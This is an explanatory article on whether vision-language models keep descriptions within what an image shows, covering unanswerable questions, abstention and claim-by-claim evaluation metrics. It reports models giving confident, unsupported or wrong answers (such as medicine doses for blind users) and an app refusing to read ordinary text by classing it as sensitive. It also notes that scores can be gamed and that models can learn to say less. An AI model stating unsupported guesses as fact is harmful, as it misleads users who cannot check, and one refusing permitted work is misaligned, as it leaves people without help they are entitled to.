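# Whether vision-language models describe only what an image shows: answerable and unanswerable questions

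## What does it mean for a description to stay within what an image shows?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read receipts and charts, and answer questions about a scene. Blind people use them through phone apps that describe what the camera is pointing at. In a VLM's reply, a sentence about something the picture does not show looks the same as a sentence about something plainly in it.

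A description stays within the image when it states only the visible evidence, meaning what a careful viewer could establish from that image using only ordinary knowledge. Human describers followed a similar rule well before VLMs existed. The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009), a guide for people who describe plays, films and museum pieces to blind audiences, gives its first rule as "what you see is what you say". A describer should report that a man is clenching his fist but not that he is furious, and should call someone a mother or a brother-in-law only if the describer knows it.

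### How a picture becomes text

Most VLMs have three parts, which Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these systems, sets out in order. A visual encoder cuts the image into small patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a visual token. A connecting module converts the visual tokens into a form that a language model can take in. The language model then writes the reply one token at a time, a token here being a word or a piece of a word. If V stands for the visual tokens and w₁ to wₙ for the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor for each token:

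$$P(\text{reply} \mid V) = P(w_1 \mid V) \times P(w_2 \mid V, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid V, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

The formula means that each new token depends on the picture and all the text before it. This also holds for newer models that have no encoder and pass the raw patches almost directly to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with the usual one.

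A model can describe things an image doesn't show because some next token is always the most probable, whether or not the image has any bearing on it. After the words "the paper cup holds", a language model that had never seen an image would favour "coffee". "I cannot tell" is also a string of tokens, so whether the model produces it depends on its probability relative to continuations like "coffee".

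Training does not automatically correct this, because the usual training score is computed only on the text. In the encoder-free models of Chen and colleagues, the error on image-and-text data fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During that drop, the share of attention going to the picture at one layer rose from 0.217 to 0.645. (Attention is how the network weighs other tokens when it computes the next one.) They hypothesize that the visual tokens improved slowly because they carried little useful information early on and so received little attention from the text tokens.

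Trained models show traces of the same imbalance. Each layer of a language model contains an attention module, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token by itself. *FADE* (2026) found that attention collects visual evidence for the right answer, while the feed-forward modules in layers 16 to 22 add expectations learned from language that can override that evidence. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) found that the image's share of attention shrinks as the reply grows longer, although visual tokens usually far outnumber text tokens in the input. Attention weights are only a rough guide to what decides an answer, but these findings are a reason to trust the end of a long description less than its beginning.

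The effect on answers can be large. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) asked 16 VLMs to count parts of familiar things in 554 pairs of images. Each pair had an ordinary picture and one with the wrong number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones, while people's fell only from 98.9% to 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They did this more often when a part had been removed (about two times in three) than when one had been added (between 22% and 36% of the time). Instructing them to count only what they actually saw raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four of them raised accuracy by only 3.8 points.

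The right answer was visible in all of those pictures. When a picture doesn't contain the answer, there is even less to counter the expectation.

### One photograph and six questions

For example, a photograph taken at dusk might show a woman at a bus stop holding a closed red umbrella. A lidded paper cup is on the bench, the pavement is wet, and a sticker hides the lower half of the timetable, where the late departures are. Even "at dusk" comes from the photographer, since dawn could look much the same. The American Council of the Blind warns describers about this confusion when the sun is low.

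| Question | What the photograph offers | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| What is she holding? | The thing is in view (a label question) | A red umbrella. |
| Is the umbrella open? | Its condition is in view (a state question) | No, it is closed. |
| What is in the cup? | The lid hides the contents | I can't tell; the cup has a lid on. |
| When does the last bus leave? | The sticker hides the text | I can't tell; a sticker covers that part of the timetable. |
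| Whom is she waiting for? | Nothing that a camera could record | The picture doesn't show whether she is waiting for anyone. |
| What colour is her dog? | No dog | There is no dog in the picture. |

A label question asks what a visible thing is, and a state question asks about its visible condition, such as open, wet or red. The cup, the timetable and the person she may be waiting for belong to the hidden context, which consists of facts about the scene that the image does not show. Something may cover them, they may lie outside the frame, or they may be causes, intentions or events at another time.

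The replies follow *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021), which sorts such questions by why they have no answer and proposes a response to each kind. For hidden or non-visual facts, Davis recommends "I don't think it's possible to tell". If the question has a false premise, such as asking the colour of a horse when there is no horse, it is better to deny the premise. The denial should apply only to the picture. "There is no dog in the picture" is correct, but "she has no dog" would be another guess, because the dog may be at home. The question about whom she is waiting for also has a less obvious premise, that she is waiting for a person, when she may only be waiting for the bus.

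A good reply that declines to answer also says what prevents an answer. *VB* (Tripathi, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell what is visible in a photograph, requires a reason code with each abstention because different obstacles call for different remedies. Lifting a lid or moving the camera can reveal a hidden object, but another photograph probably won't reveal whom the woman has in mind.

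### Supported, contradicted, undetermined

Each sentence in a description makes one or more claims, and an image can stand in three relations to a claim. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, carried the scheme over from research on text. An image supports a claim if it holds enough evidence to conclude that the claim is true, and contradicts it if it holds enough to conclude that the claim is false. Otherwise the claim is undetermined. (Their own labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral.) Writing i for the image, h for the claim and ⊨ for "entails", the three verdicts are

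- supported: i ⊨ h
- contradicted: i ⊨ ¬h
- undetermined: i ⊭ h and i ⊭ ¬h

The bus stop image supports "she has an umbrella", contradicts "the umbrella is open" and leaves "the cup holds coffee" undetermined. *VEglue* (2024), a paper on testing systems that assign these verdicts, has an example similar to the woman's, in which a picture shows a girl and a boy and the claim that they are waiting for their father is neutral.

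Strict entailment would be too demanding for photographs. Wet pavement does not entail rain, since a street-cleaning lorry might have wet it. Tripathi uses a weaker standard, under which a photo supports a claim if a careful human would answer yes from the photo "with reasonable confidence", and contradicts it if the same person would answer no with the same confidence. This standard is more usable and matches the idea of a careful viewer with ordinary knowledge, but it makes borderline verdicts depend on the viewer. Many people would accept "it has rained" from the wet pavement and the umbrella together, but a cautious viewer might not.

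Viewers often disagree about what an image shows. In *e-SNLI-VE*, Do, Camburu and colleagues (2020) re-examined a dataset that Xie and colleagues had made by taking labelled pairs of captions and claims and replacing each caption with its original photograph. A photograph shows more than its caption, so it settled many claims that the caption had left open. About 31% of the "neutral" labels were wrong, compared with about 1% for each of the other two labels. After the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets were relabelled, only about 62% stayed neutral. When three of the researchers independently labelled 100 random examples, all three agreed on just 54. They disagreed about emotions read from faces, matters of taste ("the sign is ugly") and loose words such as "crowded".

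So "undetermined" is the hardest verdict to assign. An annotator can justify "supported" by pointing at the umbrella, but to justify "undetermined" the annotator must have searched the whole image and found nothing that settles the question. Someone with sharper eyes or more knowledge may still find something that does.

### Answerable questions and the option to abstain

Claims are given verdicts, while questions are classed as answerable or unanswerable. A question is answerable if the visible evidence settles its answer. A photograph of a closed umbrella contradicts the claim that the umbrella is open, but the question "Is the umbrella open?" is still answerable because the photograph supports the answer "no."

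Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, give a formal version. Let x = (I, q) be an image together with a question, and let 𝒴 be the set of possible answers. The pair is answerable if the available evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer y* in 𝒴. A model f must either give an answer or abstain, and it behaves correctly when

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y^{*} & \text{if } x \text{ is answerable} \\ \text{ABSTAIN} & \text{if } x \text{ is unanswerable} \end{cases}$$

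"At least one" allows a question to have more than one correct answer, such as "an umbrella" and "a closed red umbrella". "Unambiguously" excludes questions with several conflicting answers that are equally defensible. If two women stood at the stop, each holding something different, "what is the woman holding?" would be unanswerable under this definition, even though both objects are fully visible.

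Abstention is a reply that says the image does not settle the question. It is correct for the cup but wrong for the umbrella, where it would be a false abstention, which means declining a question that the image does answer. False abstentions matter because a model that always abstained would never make an unsupported guess but would be useless. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) finds that the same models behave very differently under direct answering, in which the model gets only the question, and explicit judgement, in which the prompt asks whether the image can answer it.

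Answerability is a property of the image and the question. Whether a particular model is likely to answer correctly is a separate matter, as *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) points out. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to "I don't know". *Lost in Contrast* (2026) tests both. On photographs of food, a model should abstain if it cannot recognise the dish, so the paper sets the labels separately for each model. Abstention is correct when the model does not rank the correct dish first and also fails in ten independent attempts. On VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, abstention is correct when the image lacks the information, so the labels are the same for every model. A model that cannot name a clearly visible dish may be wise to say so, but the photograph still contains the answer. Davis uses a different phrase for this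 kind of doubt, "I can't judge", which leaves open that somebody else could.

### A guess can be true and still have no support

Suppose a VLM states that the woman's umbrella is open and that the cup holds coffee. The photograph shows that the first statement is false. The second may well be true, but even if it is, the photograph doesn't support it, because the lid hides the contents and the photograph would look the same if the cup held tea.

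The two faults need different tests and different fixes. Checking answers against the facts catches the mistake about the open umbrella, but it counts the guess about the coffee as correct whenever the guess happens to be right. Only checking the answer against the image shows that it was a guess. Better vision could fix the umbrella mistake, but no model can see through a lid, so it has to decline to say what is underneath. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) calls the second fault "ungrounded inferences", and its examples include answering "what job does she have?" from a picture of a woman. Researchers more often call it hallucination, though they disagree about whether the word covers a guess that turns out to be right.

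A sighted user can often catch a false statement by looking at the picture again, and can at least notice when something is hidden, such as the contents of a cup with a lid. A blind user usually can do neither. According to OpenAI, one early tester of the description app Be My AI told its makers that it had "very confidently" reported a menu item that was not there. Interviews in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) suggest that these users often cannot tell whether an error came from the photo or the model's prediction, and that they tend to blame their own aim or lighting. Research cited in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) found that they were more likely than sighted evaluators to think a fluent wrong answer plausible.

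Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. Of 549 questions the researchers counted as answerable, the app got 22.2% wholly or partly wrong and abstained on 10.8%. Some errors concerned medicine doses, such as 100 mg in place of 200 mg. When one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the app replied that none was visible, but a friend standing nearby could see some. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. The app declined most often when people asked it to read text, usually because it classed the content as sensitive rather than because the image lacked the answer. When the text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer instead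 of abstaining.

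## Which questions can one photograph answer, and which can it not?

A photograph normally contains enough information to answer label and state questions, and a model that gets one wrong has misperceived the picture. A model can't answer questions about hidden context from the photograph alone, however accurately it perceives the image.

More thought doesn't help with questions a photograph can't answer. Davis retells an exchange, attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which one person asks whether the President is sitting or standing at this moment. The other doesn't know, and the first replies, "Think harder." The second person knows that this won't work, though Davis adds that it is not easy to say how they know.

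Many questions about visible things cannot be answered from a photograph. The lettering on a sign may be too small to read, and some conditions of an object do not affect how it looks. Sorting questions by what prevents an answer, as well as by what they ask about, is therefore useful.

### What stands in the way

Davis does this with an ordinary snapshot of a picnic. Seven of the thirteen categories cover sensible questions that a decent photograph may fail to answer:

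- The detail is too fine. Is the woman in the centre wearing lipstick?
- Something covers the answer. Is there lemonade in the plastic pitcher with the red lid?
- The answer lies outside the frame. What is casting the shadow on the edge of the blanket?
- A flat picture leaves a spatial relation open. Which of two women is taller?
- The picture probably holds the answer for a viewer with the right general knowledge. What is the striped rug made of, and which decade does the photo date from?
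- Some photographs would show the answer, but this one happens not to. What are the people eating for lunch?
- Hardly any photograph could show it. Does the woman in the centre have perfect pitch?

The other six are false premises (asking the colour of a horse that isn't in the picture), very poor-quality pictures, questions unrelated to the picture ("What is the capital of Alaska?"), remarks that aren't questions, nonsense ("What did the rug eat for lunch?") and gibberish.

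Tripathi's benchmark VB sorts its 100 base photographs by eight visibility factors. The largest groups are gaze direction and occlusion (something blocking the view), with 20 photographs each. When two factors apply to a photograph, VB uses the one that ranks higher in a fixed order, with occlusion first. Occlusion includes frosted glass but not clear glass.

Unlike Davis, VB includes questions about visibility itself. If a sign is too far away to read, "What does the sign say?" can't be answered from the photo, but "Is the sign text readable?" can be answered "no." A factor in VB can therefore explain either a "no" or an abstention. The table below matches the two lists, loosely in places, and adds what a person could do about each gap.

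| What stands in the way | Example from Davis | Factor and example in VB | What stays open | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail too small, dark or blurred | Is she wearing lipstick? | Lighting or distance: is the sign text readable? Augmented vision required: is the fine print readable? | Label or state | Move closer, add light, magnify, retake the photo |
| Flat view of a deep scene | Who is taller? | Gaze direction: is Pat looking at the mug? | State | Photograph it from another angle, or measure |
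| The viewer lacks knowledge | What is the rug made of? | No matching factor | Usually a label | Ask an expert |
| Something in front | Is there lemonade in the pitcher? | Occlusion: is the metal key blade visible? | Hidden context | Remove the blocker or walk round it |
| Edge of the frame | What is casting the shadow? | Out of frame: is the dog visible? | Hidden context | Turn the camera or step back |
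| This photo lacks the clue | What are they eating for lunch? | Insufficient context: is the correct key visible? | Hidden context | Ask someone, or find another photo |
| Cameras can't record it | Does she have perfect pitch? | Inherently non-visual: is the device PIN visible anywhere? Second-order: does Bob know Alice cannot see the card? | Hidden context | Ask the person; sometimes none |
| The question is at fault | What colour is the horse? | No matching factor | Nothing to find | Correct the premise, or ask what the questioner means |

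The second-order factor fits its row least well. A photograph can't show what Bob knows, but it can show where he and Alice are standing and which way they face, and sometimes that is enough to answer the question.

Some questions can't be answered even with sources beyond the photo. If a photo shows a picnic from decades ago and nobody can name the people in it, there is no one to ask what they were talking about.

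Test sets don't cover these rows evenly. In He and Chen's benchmark of natural photographs, most of the gaps concern things that are too small or hidden behind something, and only 1.73% require external or non-visual information. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles questions such as whom the woman at the bus stop is waiting for.

### Cases on the boundary

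Suppose there is a tree behind the bus stop. Anyone can see that it is a tree. The shape of the leaves may show that it is an oak, but the species may depend on the acorns or the underside of a leaf, which the camera didn't capture. All three labels concern the same visible thing. Because every oak of a given species is an oak, and every oak is a tree, the probability can only stay level or fall as the label gets finer:

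$$P(\text{species} \mid \text{image}) \le P(\text{oak} \mid \text{image}) \le P(\text{tree} \mid \text{image})$$

So "What is that?" can be answerable at one level and unanswerable at the next, and a good reply stops at the finest level the picture supports. That level depends partly on who is looking. Davis can't identify the picnic tree from its trunk, but acknowledges that somebody else might. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with dogs. Five people looked at a photograph of two large black dogs snarling at each other and judged the claim that the pit bulls were snarling. Two accepted it, two rejected it and one couldn't tell. Their explanations focused on whether the dogs were pit bulls, and judging that requires knowledge of the breed.

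"Locked" sounds like a state, just as "closed" does, but a locked door and an unlocked one can look identical. *AdaManip* (2025), a robotics paper, simulates safes, doors and microwaves whose lock state can't be seen. A robot that learns only from demonstrations in which the lock state was known in advance has to pick at random between pulling the door and unlocking it. The paper's robots instead learn to pull first, and to turn the key or press the button if nothing moves. They face the same uncertainty about which way a knob turns and whether a lamp has a button to push or a knob to rotate. "Is it locked?" therefore usually belongs with questions about hidden context, and to answer it someone has to try the handle. It becomes a state question again if the photograph shows a bolt drawn across the gap.

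Recent rain is a strong inference from the wet pavement. In *The Abduction of Sherlock Holmes*, Hessel, Hwang and colleagues (2022) collected 363,000 such inferences from 103,000 images. Workers marked a visible clue, wrote down what it suggested and rated their confidence. They called 31% of their inferences definite, 51% likely and 18% possible. Hessel and colleagues use rain from wet pavement as an example of an inference that is very probably true, but they note that the link holds "strongly but not always". Even the inferences rated definite, they add, almost always go beyond what strictly follows. The rest of the scene can strengthen or weaken such an inference. If car roofs are wet too, a street-cleaning lorry is an unlikely explanation, but it is a good one if the only wet area is a strip along the kerb.

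The inference from the Eiffel Tower to Paris is so strong that most people don't notice making it. A photograph of the tower may include no text naming the city, and a half-size replica stands in Las Vegas, but hardly anyone would object to a description that named Paris. One of the images in Hessel and colleagues shows a road accident and an Ohio licence plate, which suggests that the accident happened in Ohio. That inference has the same form but is much weaker, because a car registered in Ohio can crash in another state.

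Davis accepts answers that draw on general knowledge, but VB's instructions restrict the model to the pixels ("do not use world knowledge"), which would rule out "Paris". Taken literally, the restriction would also rule out "umbrella", since nobody can name an umbrella without knowing what umbrellas look like. It makes more sense as a ban on filling gaps with expectations, which would make "Paris" a borderline case. If the standard is what a careful viewer with ordinary knowledge would conclude, the visible evidence supports "Paris".

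However, ordinary knowledge can't include knowing the people in the picture because, as Davis points out, someone with the right knowledge of them could answer any question. For example, a friend who recognises the woman at the picnic may know that she has perfect pitch.

Famous people fall between the friend and the Eiffel Tower, because many viewers would recognise a former president but strangers can resemble him. Davis imagines a photo of a tall, thin African-American man shaking hands with a terrorist. Somebody asks what Obama is doing with the terrorist. The system takes the name from the question, not the picture, and replies that Obama is shaking hands with him. The answer then spreads on social media with the system's authority behind it.

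### Whose knowledge, and how sure?

Two things vary across these cases: what the viewer already knows, and how sure the viewer has to be. Let K stand for the viewer's background knowledge and τ for the required confidence, somewhere between one half and one. With i for the image and h for the claim, as before, the three verdicts become

- supported: P(h | i, K) ≥ τ
- contradicted: P(h | i, K) ≤ 1 − τ
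- undetermined: anything in between

This is one way to define the "reasonable confidence" that Tripathi asks of a careful human. A botanist and a commuter have different K, so only one of them may be able to identify the species of oak from the same photograph. Whether wet pavement supports a claim of recent rain depends more on τ. A viewer who puts the chance of recent rain at 90% should call the claim supported if τ is 0.85 and undetermined if it is 0.95. The photograph does not determine the right threshold. A casual caption can use a lower one than a description that someone will use to choose a medicine.

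A photograph supports a claim only if the claim is highly probable and the photograph raises that probability above what background knowledge alone would give. Perfect pitch is rare, so a person who had never seen the picnic photo could be almost certain that the woman in the centre lacks it. That claim would pass any reasonable probability threshold even though the photo adds no evidence for it.

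Careful people disagree about some claims, as we would expect if K and τ differ from person to person. Riedler and colleagues had five people judge each of 225 claims against a photograph. All five agreed on 92 claims, one person dissented on 68, and the votes on the other 65 were more evenly split. People were fairly confident even on claims that split three to two, averaging 4.76 on a six-point scale, compared with 5.41 on unanimous claims. A viewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that another careful viewer would agree.

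The disagreements mostly involved "undetermined". Each claim already had a verdict from an earlier dataset, and the new majority changed that verdict to undetermined for 22.67% of the claims marked as supported and 14.67% of those marked as contradicted. Direct switches between supported and contradicted were rare. This would be expected if people mostly see the same things but differ over how much evidence is enough. All 225 claims came from a pool that a written caption had left open, so people would probably disagree less about plain questions such as what a woman is holding.

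The same five people had also judged each claim against the caption alone, and they were unanimous slightly more often then, on 105 claims. Across the whole set, replacing the caption with the photograph did not clearly change how much they disagreed. One caption mentioned only a man, a gun and a dog, and all five said it didn't settle whether a hunter was posing with his dog. The photograph added evidence, but they gave weight to different parts of it. Two still thought the claim was unsettled, two rejected it because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one accepted it because he was evidently hunting.

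In another pair, the claim was that a dog playing with a football was happy. Three people voted undetermined and two voted supported, and each voted the same way whether judging from the caption or the photograph. The three held that it is hard to tell whether a dog is happy, while the other two assumed that a playing dog most likely is.

Some disagreements arise because one viewer sees a detail that another misses. Do and colleagues describe a photograph with an American flag that is very hard to make out in the background. A viewer who spots the flag will call the claim about it "supported", while one who misses it may choose "undetermined" or even "contradicted".

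People can give different correct answers to the same question, so disagreement alone doesn't make a question unanswerable. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) studied 44,955 questions about images, each with ten answers that were not all identical. They asked five crowd workers per question why the answers differed. Workers could choose several reasons, and a reason counted if at least two workers chose it. Ambiguity applied to 81.3% of the questions, differences in level of detail ("plane" and "Boeing") to 72.9%, and synonyms to 68.3%. Poor image quality applied to 23.8% of the questions from blind people but only 2.6% of those in a comparison set from sighted people.

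*VLM-UQBench* (2026) still uses these workers' labels to separate test items with a bad image from those with a bad question. Discarding every question to which people gave different answers would remove many that can be answered from the picture.

### People also describe more than they see

Agreement between people doesn't prove that a photograph shows what they describe either, since several people can make the same guess. Flickr30K contains more than 30,000 photographs, each with five captions by crowd workers, and researchers have used it widely to train and test captioning systems. The claims that Riedler and colleagues studied are also based on its photographs. The researchers who built its smaller predecessor held that such captions "focus only on the information that can be obtained from the image alone".

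van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, shows otherwise. One photograph has a blond young woman and a bald man with folded arms looking at each other indoors. One caption says roughly that. The other four turn the scene into a workplace, and three of them make it a meeting between a manager or boss and a subordinate. In two of those, the woman is explicitly the subordinate. Nothing visible establishes any of this. A check that relied on captions agreeing with one another would have accepted the workplace, and the stereotype might have come along with it.

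van Miltenburg sorts these unwarranted inferences into six kinds:

| Kind | What a caption adds |
|---|---|
| Activity | The man is scolding the woman or discussing her job performance |
| Ethnicity | A dark-skinned person is African-American, wherever the photo comes from |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man is fastening a climbing harness in order to have fun |
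| Relation | Older people with children nearby are the parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphic designer |

Most of these additions present hidden context as ordinary description. The list came from looking through a subset of the captions, so it shows that such inferences occur but not how often. Julia Hockenmaier, the lead researcher behind Flickr30K, told the technology site Motherboard that the aim had been to collect factual descriptions and that she would not be surprised if some captions conveyed racial or gender stereotypes.

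*On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, a later paper by van Miltenburg (2020), notes that crowd workers often speculate even though their guidelines forbid it. It attributes this to workers receiving a picture without any context, since interpreting a picture often means filling in what is missing. The inferences that Hessel and colleagues collected are much the same, but each is paired with the clue that prompted it and a confidence rating. A description can give readers the same chance to judge an inference if it says "The pavement is wet, so it has probably rained" instead of "A rainy street".

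Captions from the web also go beyond the image because some of them give background that the photograph doesn't show. In *Clue*, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) examined 5,000 human-written captions from web pages and found that about 65% characterised what was visible. Others gave background, such as "this is the new general manager of the team". The writer of such a caption may well have known it was true. A model trained on the pair receives only the photograph and the sentence, and it can then write similar sentences about people it knows nothing about. Alikhani and colleagues call the result a possible "context hallucination", and consider it subtler and harder to detect than a mention of an object that isn't there.

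## How can a free description be checked claim by claim?

A long caption can mix accurate statements with background that the photograph doesn't show, and a single mark for the whole caption can't separate them. Researchers therefore check descriptions one claim at a time, usually in four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact. "She is holding an open red umbrella" contains three: she is holding an umbrella, it is red, and it is open.
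2. Set aside anything the text mentions without asserting it. "No cars are visible" names cars but doesn't place any in the picture.
3. Compare each remaining claim with the image, or with a list of facts that people have written down about it, and give a verdict.
4. Work out what share of the claims the image supports (precision) and what share of the visible content the description covers (recall).

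$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims the image supports}}{\text{all claims made}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{listed facts the description covers}}{\text{all listed facts}}$$

A model scored only on precision can do well by saying very little, while one scored only on recall can do well by saying everything that might be true. For example, "There is a woman" can be correct but is nearly useless as a description.

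Language models now do most of the splitting and checking, so the verdicts depend on what information the judging model is given. *Trust but Verify* (Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a VLM that counts the puppies in a picture and replies "There are four labradoodle puppies". A judge that has only a short caption about four puppies on a light blue rug can confirm the number but not the breed, even though the breed may be obvious in the picture.

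### Object lists and yes/no polls

CHAIR (2018), the best-known early method, compares the object words in a model's caption with the objects that human annotators marked in the image or named in their own captions. An object that appears only in the model's caption counts as a hallucination. POPE (2023) replaces the caption with yes/no questions about present and absent objects, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" Both methods take little effort to score.

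Neither CHAIR nor a yes/no poll can catch most unsupported statements about hidden context. Suppose a caption of the bus stop photograph says that the woman is waiting because her car broke down. CHAIR checks only for a car, so the sentence passes if there is one across the road, even if nothing in the image supports the stated cause. "This is Leeds" and "she wants to be home before dark" name no object on CHAIR's list, so they don't affect the score. A yes/no poll could include a question about the breakdown only if its designers had thought of it in advance, and a model that writes freely can invent details they didn't anticipate.

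Object lists also raise false alarms. "She is waiting for the bus" doesn't say that a bus is in the picture, yet CHAIR counts the bus as a hallucination if there isn't one. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call this a non-assertive mention and distinguish four types:

- Purpose: the object is what something is for, or what someone is waiting for ("a bench for people to sit on").
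- Depiction: the object appears only as a representation ("a painting of a ship").
- Negation: the caption names the object to deny it ("no cars are visible").
- Hedge: the caption offers the object as uncertain ("possibly a remote control").

One study collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five VLMs. GPT-4o then judged, from the text alone, whether each mention asserted that the object was there. CHAIR counted 46% to 54% of the mentions that did not assert this as hallucinations, depending on the model. THRONE, a later metric in which a language model decides whether a caption implies that an object exists, handled most negations correctly but was worse than CHAIR on depictions and no better overall (48% to 55%).

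Such mentions are rare, but they distort the score more as models improve. Out of 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts about 25 of those as hallucinations. About 63 of the other 950 are real hallucinations, of which CHAIR catches about 43. More than a third of the hallucinations it reports for this model are therefore false alarms. Across the four newer models that Hsu and colleagues tested, the share was 28% to 37%. For LLaVA-1.5, an older model, it was only about 2%, because that model invented objects so often. A developer could lower a model's CHAIR score by training it to hedge and negate less, even if it still invented objects just as often.

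### Pointing, checklists and rubrics

Newer methods check whole claims. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains VLMs to write captions by rewarding precision, recall against a reference caption, and good writing. A language model splits each caption into atomic claims. A claim earns credit only if it is true and a person could physically point to the thing it describes. "A red door" and "on the left" pass this test, while "happy", "family" and "adds depth" fail.

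The pointing test is mainly meant to stop models from padding captions with commentary. On DCScore, a benchmark of how correct and complete captions are, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with the pointing test, and 39.2 after training without it. When describing a picture of three stone blocks, a model trained without the test wrote about "the enduring beauty of nature". The model trained with it described the shape and surface of each block, but still called them "ancient artifacts", although nobody can establish their age by pointing at the picture.

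Ye and colleagues also found that rewarding precision can lead models to say less. To prevent this, they withheld the reward for good writing from any caption less than half or more than twice as long as the reference. Without this rule, the average caption was more than a third shorter after training than before, even though the reward still included recall.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, rely on people to establish what a picture shows. Annotators wrote a long caption for each of 300 images, with instructions to describe only what is objectively visible and not to speculate. They then broke the captions down into 14,965 yes/no checklist items, about 50 per image. A text-only language model reads a VLM's caption and marks each item as correct, wrong or not mentioned. If N stands for the number of items with each mark, the two scores are

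$$\text{Coverage} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}} + N_{\text{not mentioned}}} \qquad \text{Precision} = 100 \times \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{correct}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Coverage gives credit for mentioning something even if the caption gets it wrong. Precision assesses only what is on the checklist. If no item concerns whom the woman at the bus stop is waiting for, a caption can make up an answer without losing a point.

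Even trained annotators found it hard to avoid speculation. In the example Liu and colleagues print, the human caption of an amusement park says the light creates "a calm atmosphere". One checklist item is whether a model's caption suggests this, though the claim would fail the pointing test. The human caption's wording for the time of day, "dawn or dusk", is more careful.

In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) generate a new checklist, or rubric, for each image while the captioning model is training. The rubric generator receives the image, two reference captions and four of the model's own attempts, and lists the differences that matter. The judge that applies the rubric receives only text and is instructed not to penalise anything the rubric leaves out. It therefore penalises an invented detail, such as a husband, only if the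 rubric covers it.

To rank finished systems, they use a stricter judge that also receives the image. Its instructions treat even "plausible but unverifiable claims" as mild hallucination, worth 2 to 4 penalty points out of 10. The total score is

$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{accuracy} + \text{completeness} + \text{clarity}}{3} - 1.5 \times \text{penalty}$$

Each of the three marks is out of 10, so a "mild" hallucination takes 3 to 6 points off a total that can't exceed 10.

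### Helpfulness and truthfulness can move apart

Prabhu and colleagues tested whether models that tell the user more also make fewer unsupported statements. Their benchmark, PROVE, has roughly 10,500 questions about photographs with very detailed human captions. A language model breaks each reply into small statements about objects, attributes and relations. Helpfulness, a form of recall, measures how much of the correct answer the reply contains. Truthfulness, a form of precision, measures how much of the reply agrees with the caption or, according to a separate model, with the image itself.

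Across models, the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness scores was 0.03, practically zero. GPT-4o had the highest helpfulness score, 76.5, and scored 80.9 for truthfulness. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much weaker model, scored lower for helpfulness (72.7) but higher for truthfulness (82.6). In the InternVL2 family, going from 2 to 26 billion parameters raised helpfulness slightly, from 74.0 to 74.6, and barely changed truthfulness, from 79.5 to 79.2. These differences are small, and newer models have replaced all of these.

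Coverage and precision are more closely related in the more recent CAPEval results. In the scores that Liu and colleagues published for 14 models, the correlation between them is about 0.7, largely because the weakest models do badly on both. Among the stronger models, higher coverage still doesn't always come with higher precision. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage (80.2) with a precision of 82.5, while Qwen3-VL-32B covered less (68.5) but had the highest precision (86.1).

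The better balance between coverage and precision depends on the use. Liu and colleagues trained further models on captions from ten of these systems. Captions with higher coverage produced models that answered general questions about images better, and captions with higher precision produced better image generators. For a blind user asking about a medicine label, precision presumably matters more.

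### The dispute over undetermined claims

Researchers disagree most about undetermined claims, starting with how to define hallucination. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) defines it as inconsistency with the input or with established world knowledge. The claim that a lidded cup contains coffee is consistent with both, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) also includes anything the image doesn't support, which makes the coffee claim a hallucination.

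The SHEEP benchmark contains 20,000 replies to questions about images, in four languages. Five VLMs produced 18,400 of them. The other 1,600 are answers that people wrote to imitate the models' mistakes, plus machine translations of those answers into the other languages, which the researchers corrected. Three annotators marked the hallucinated words in each reply.

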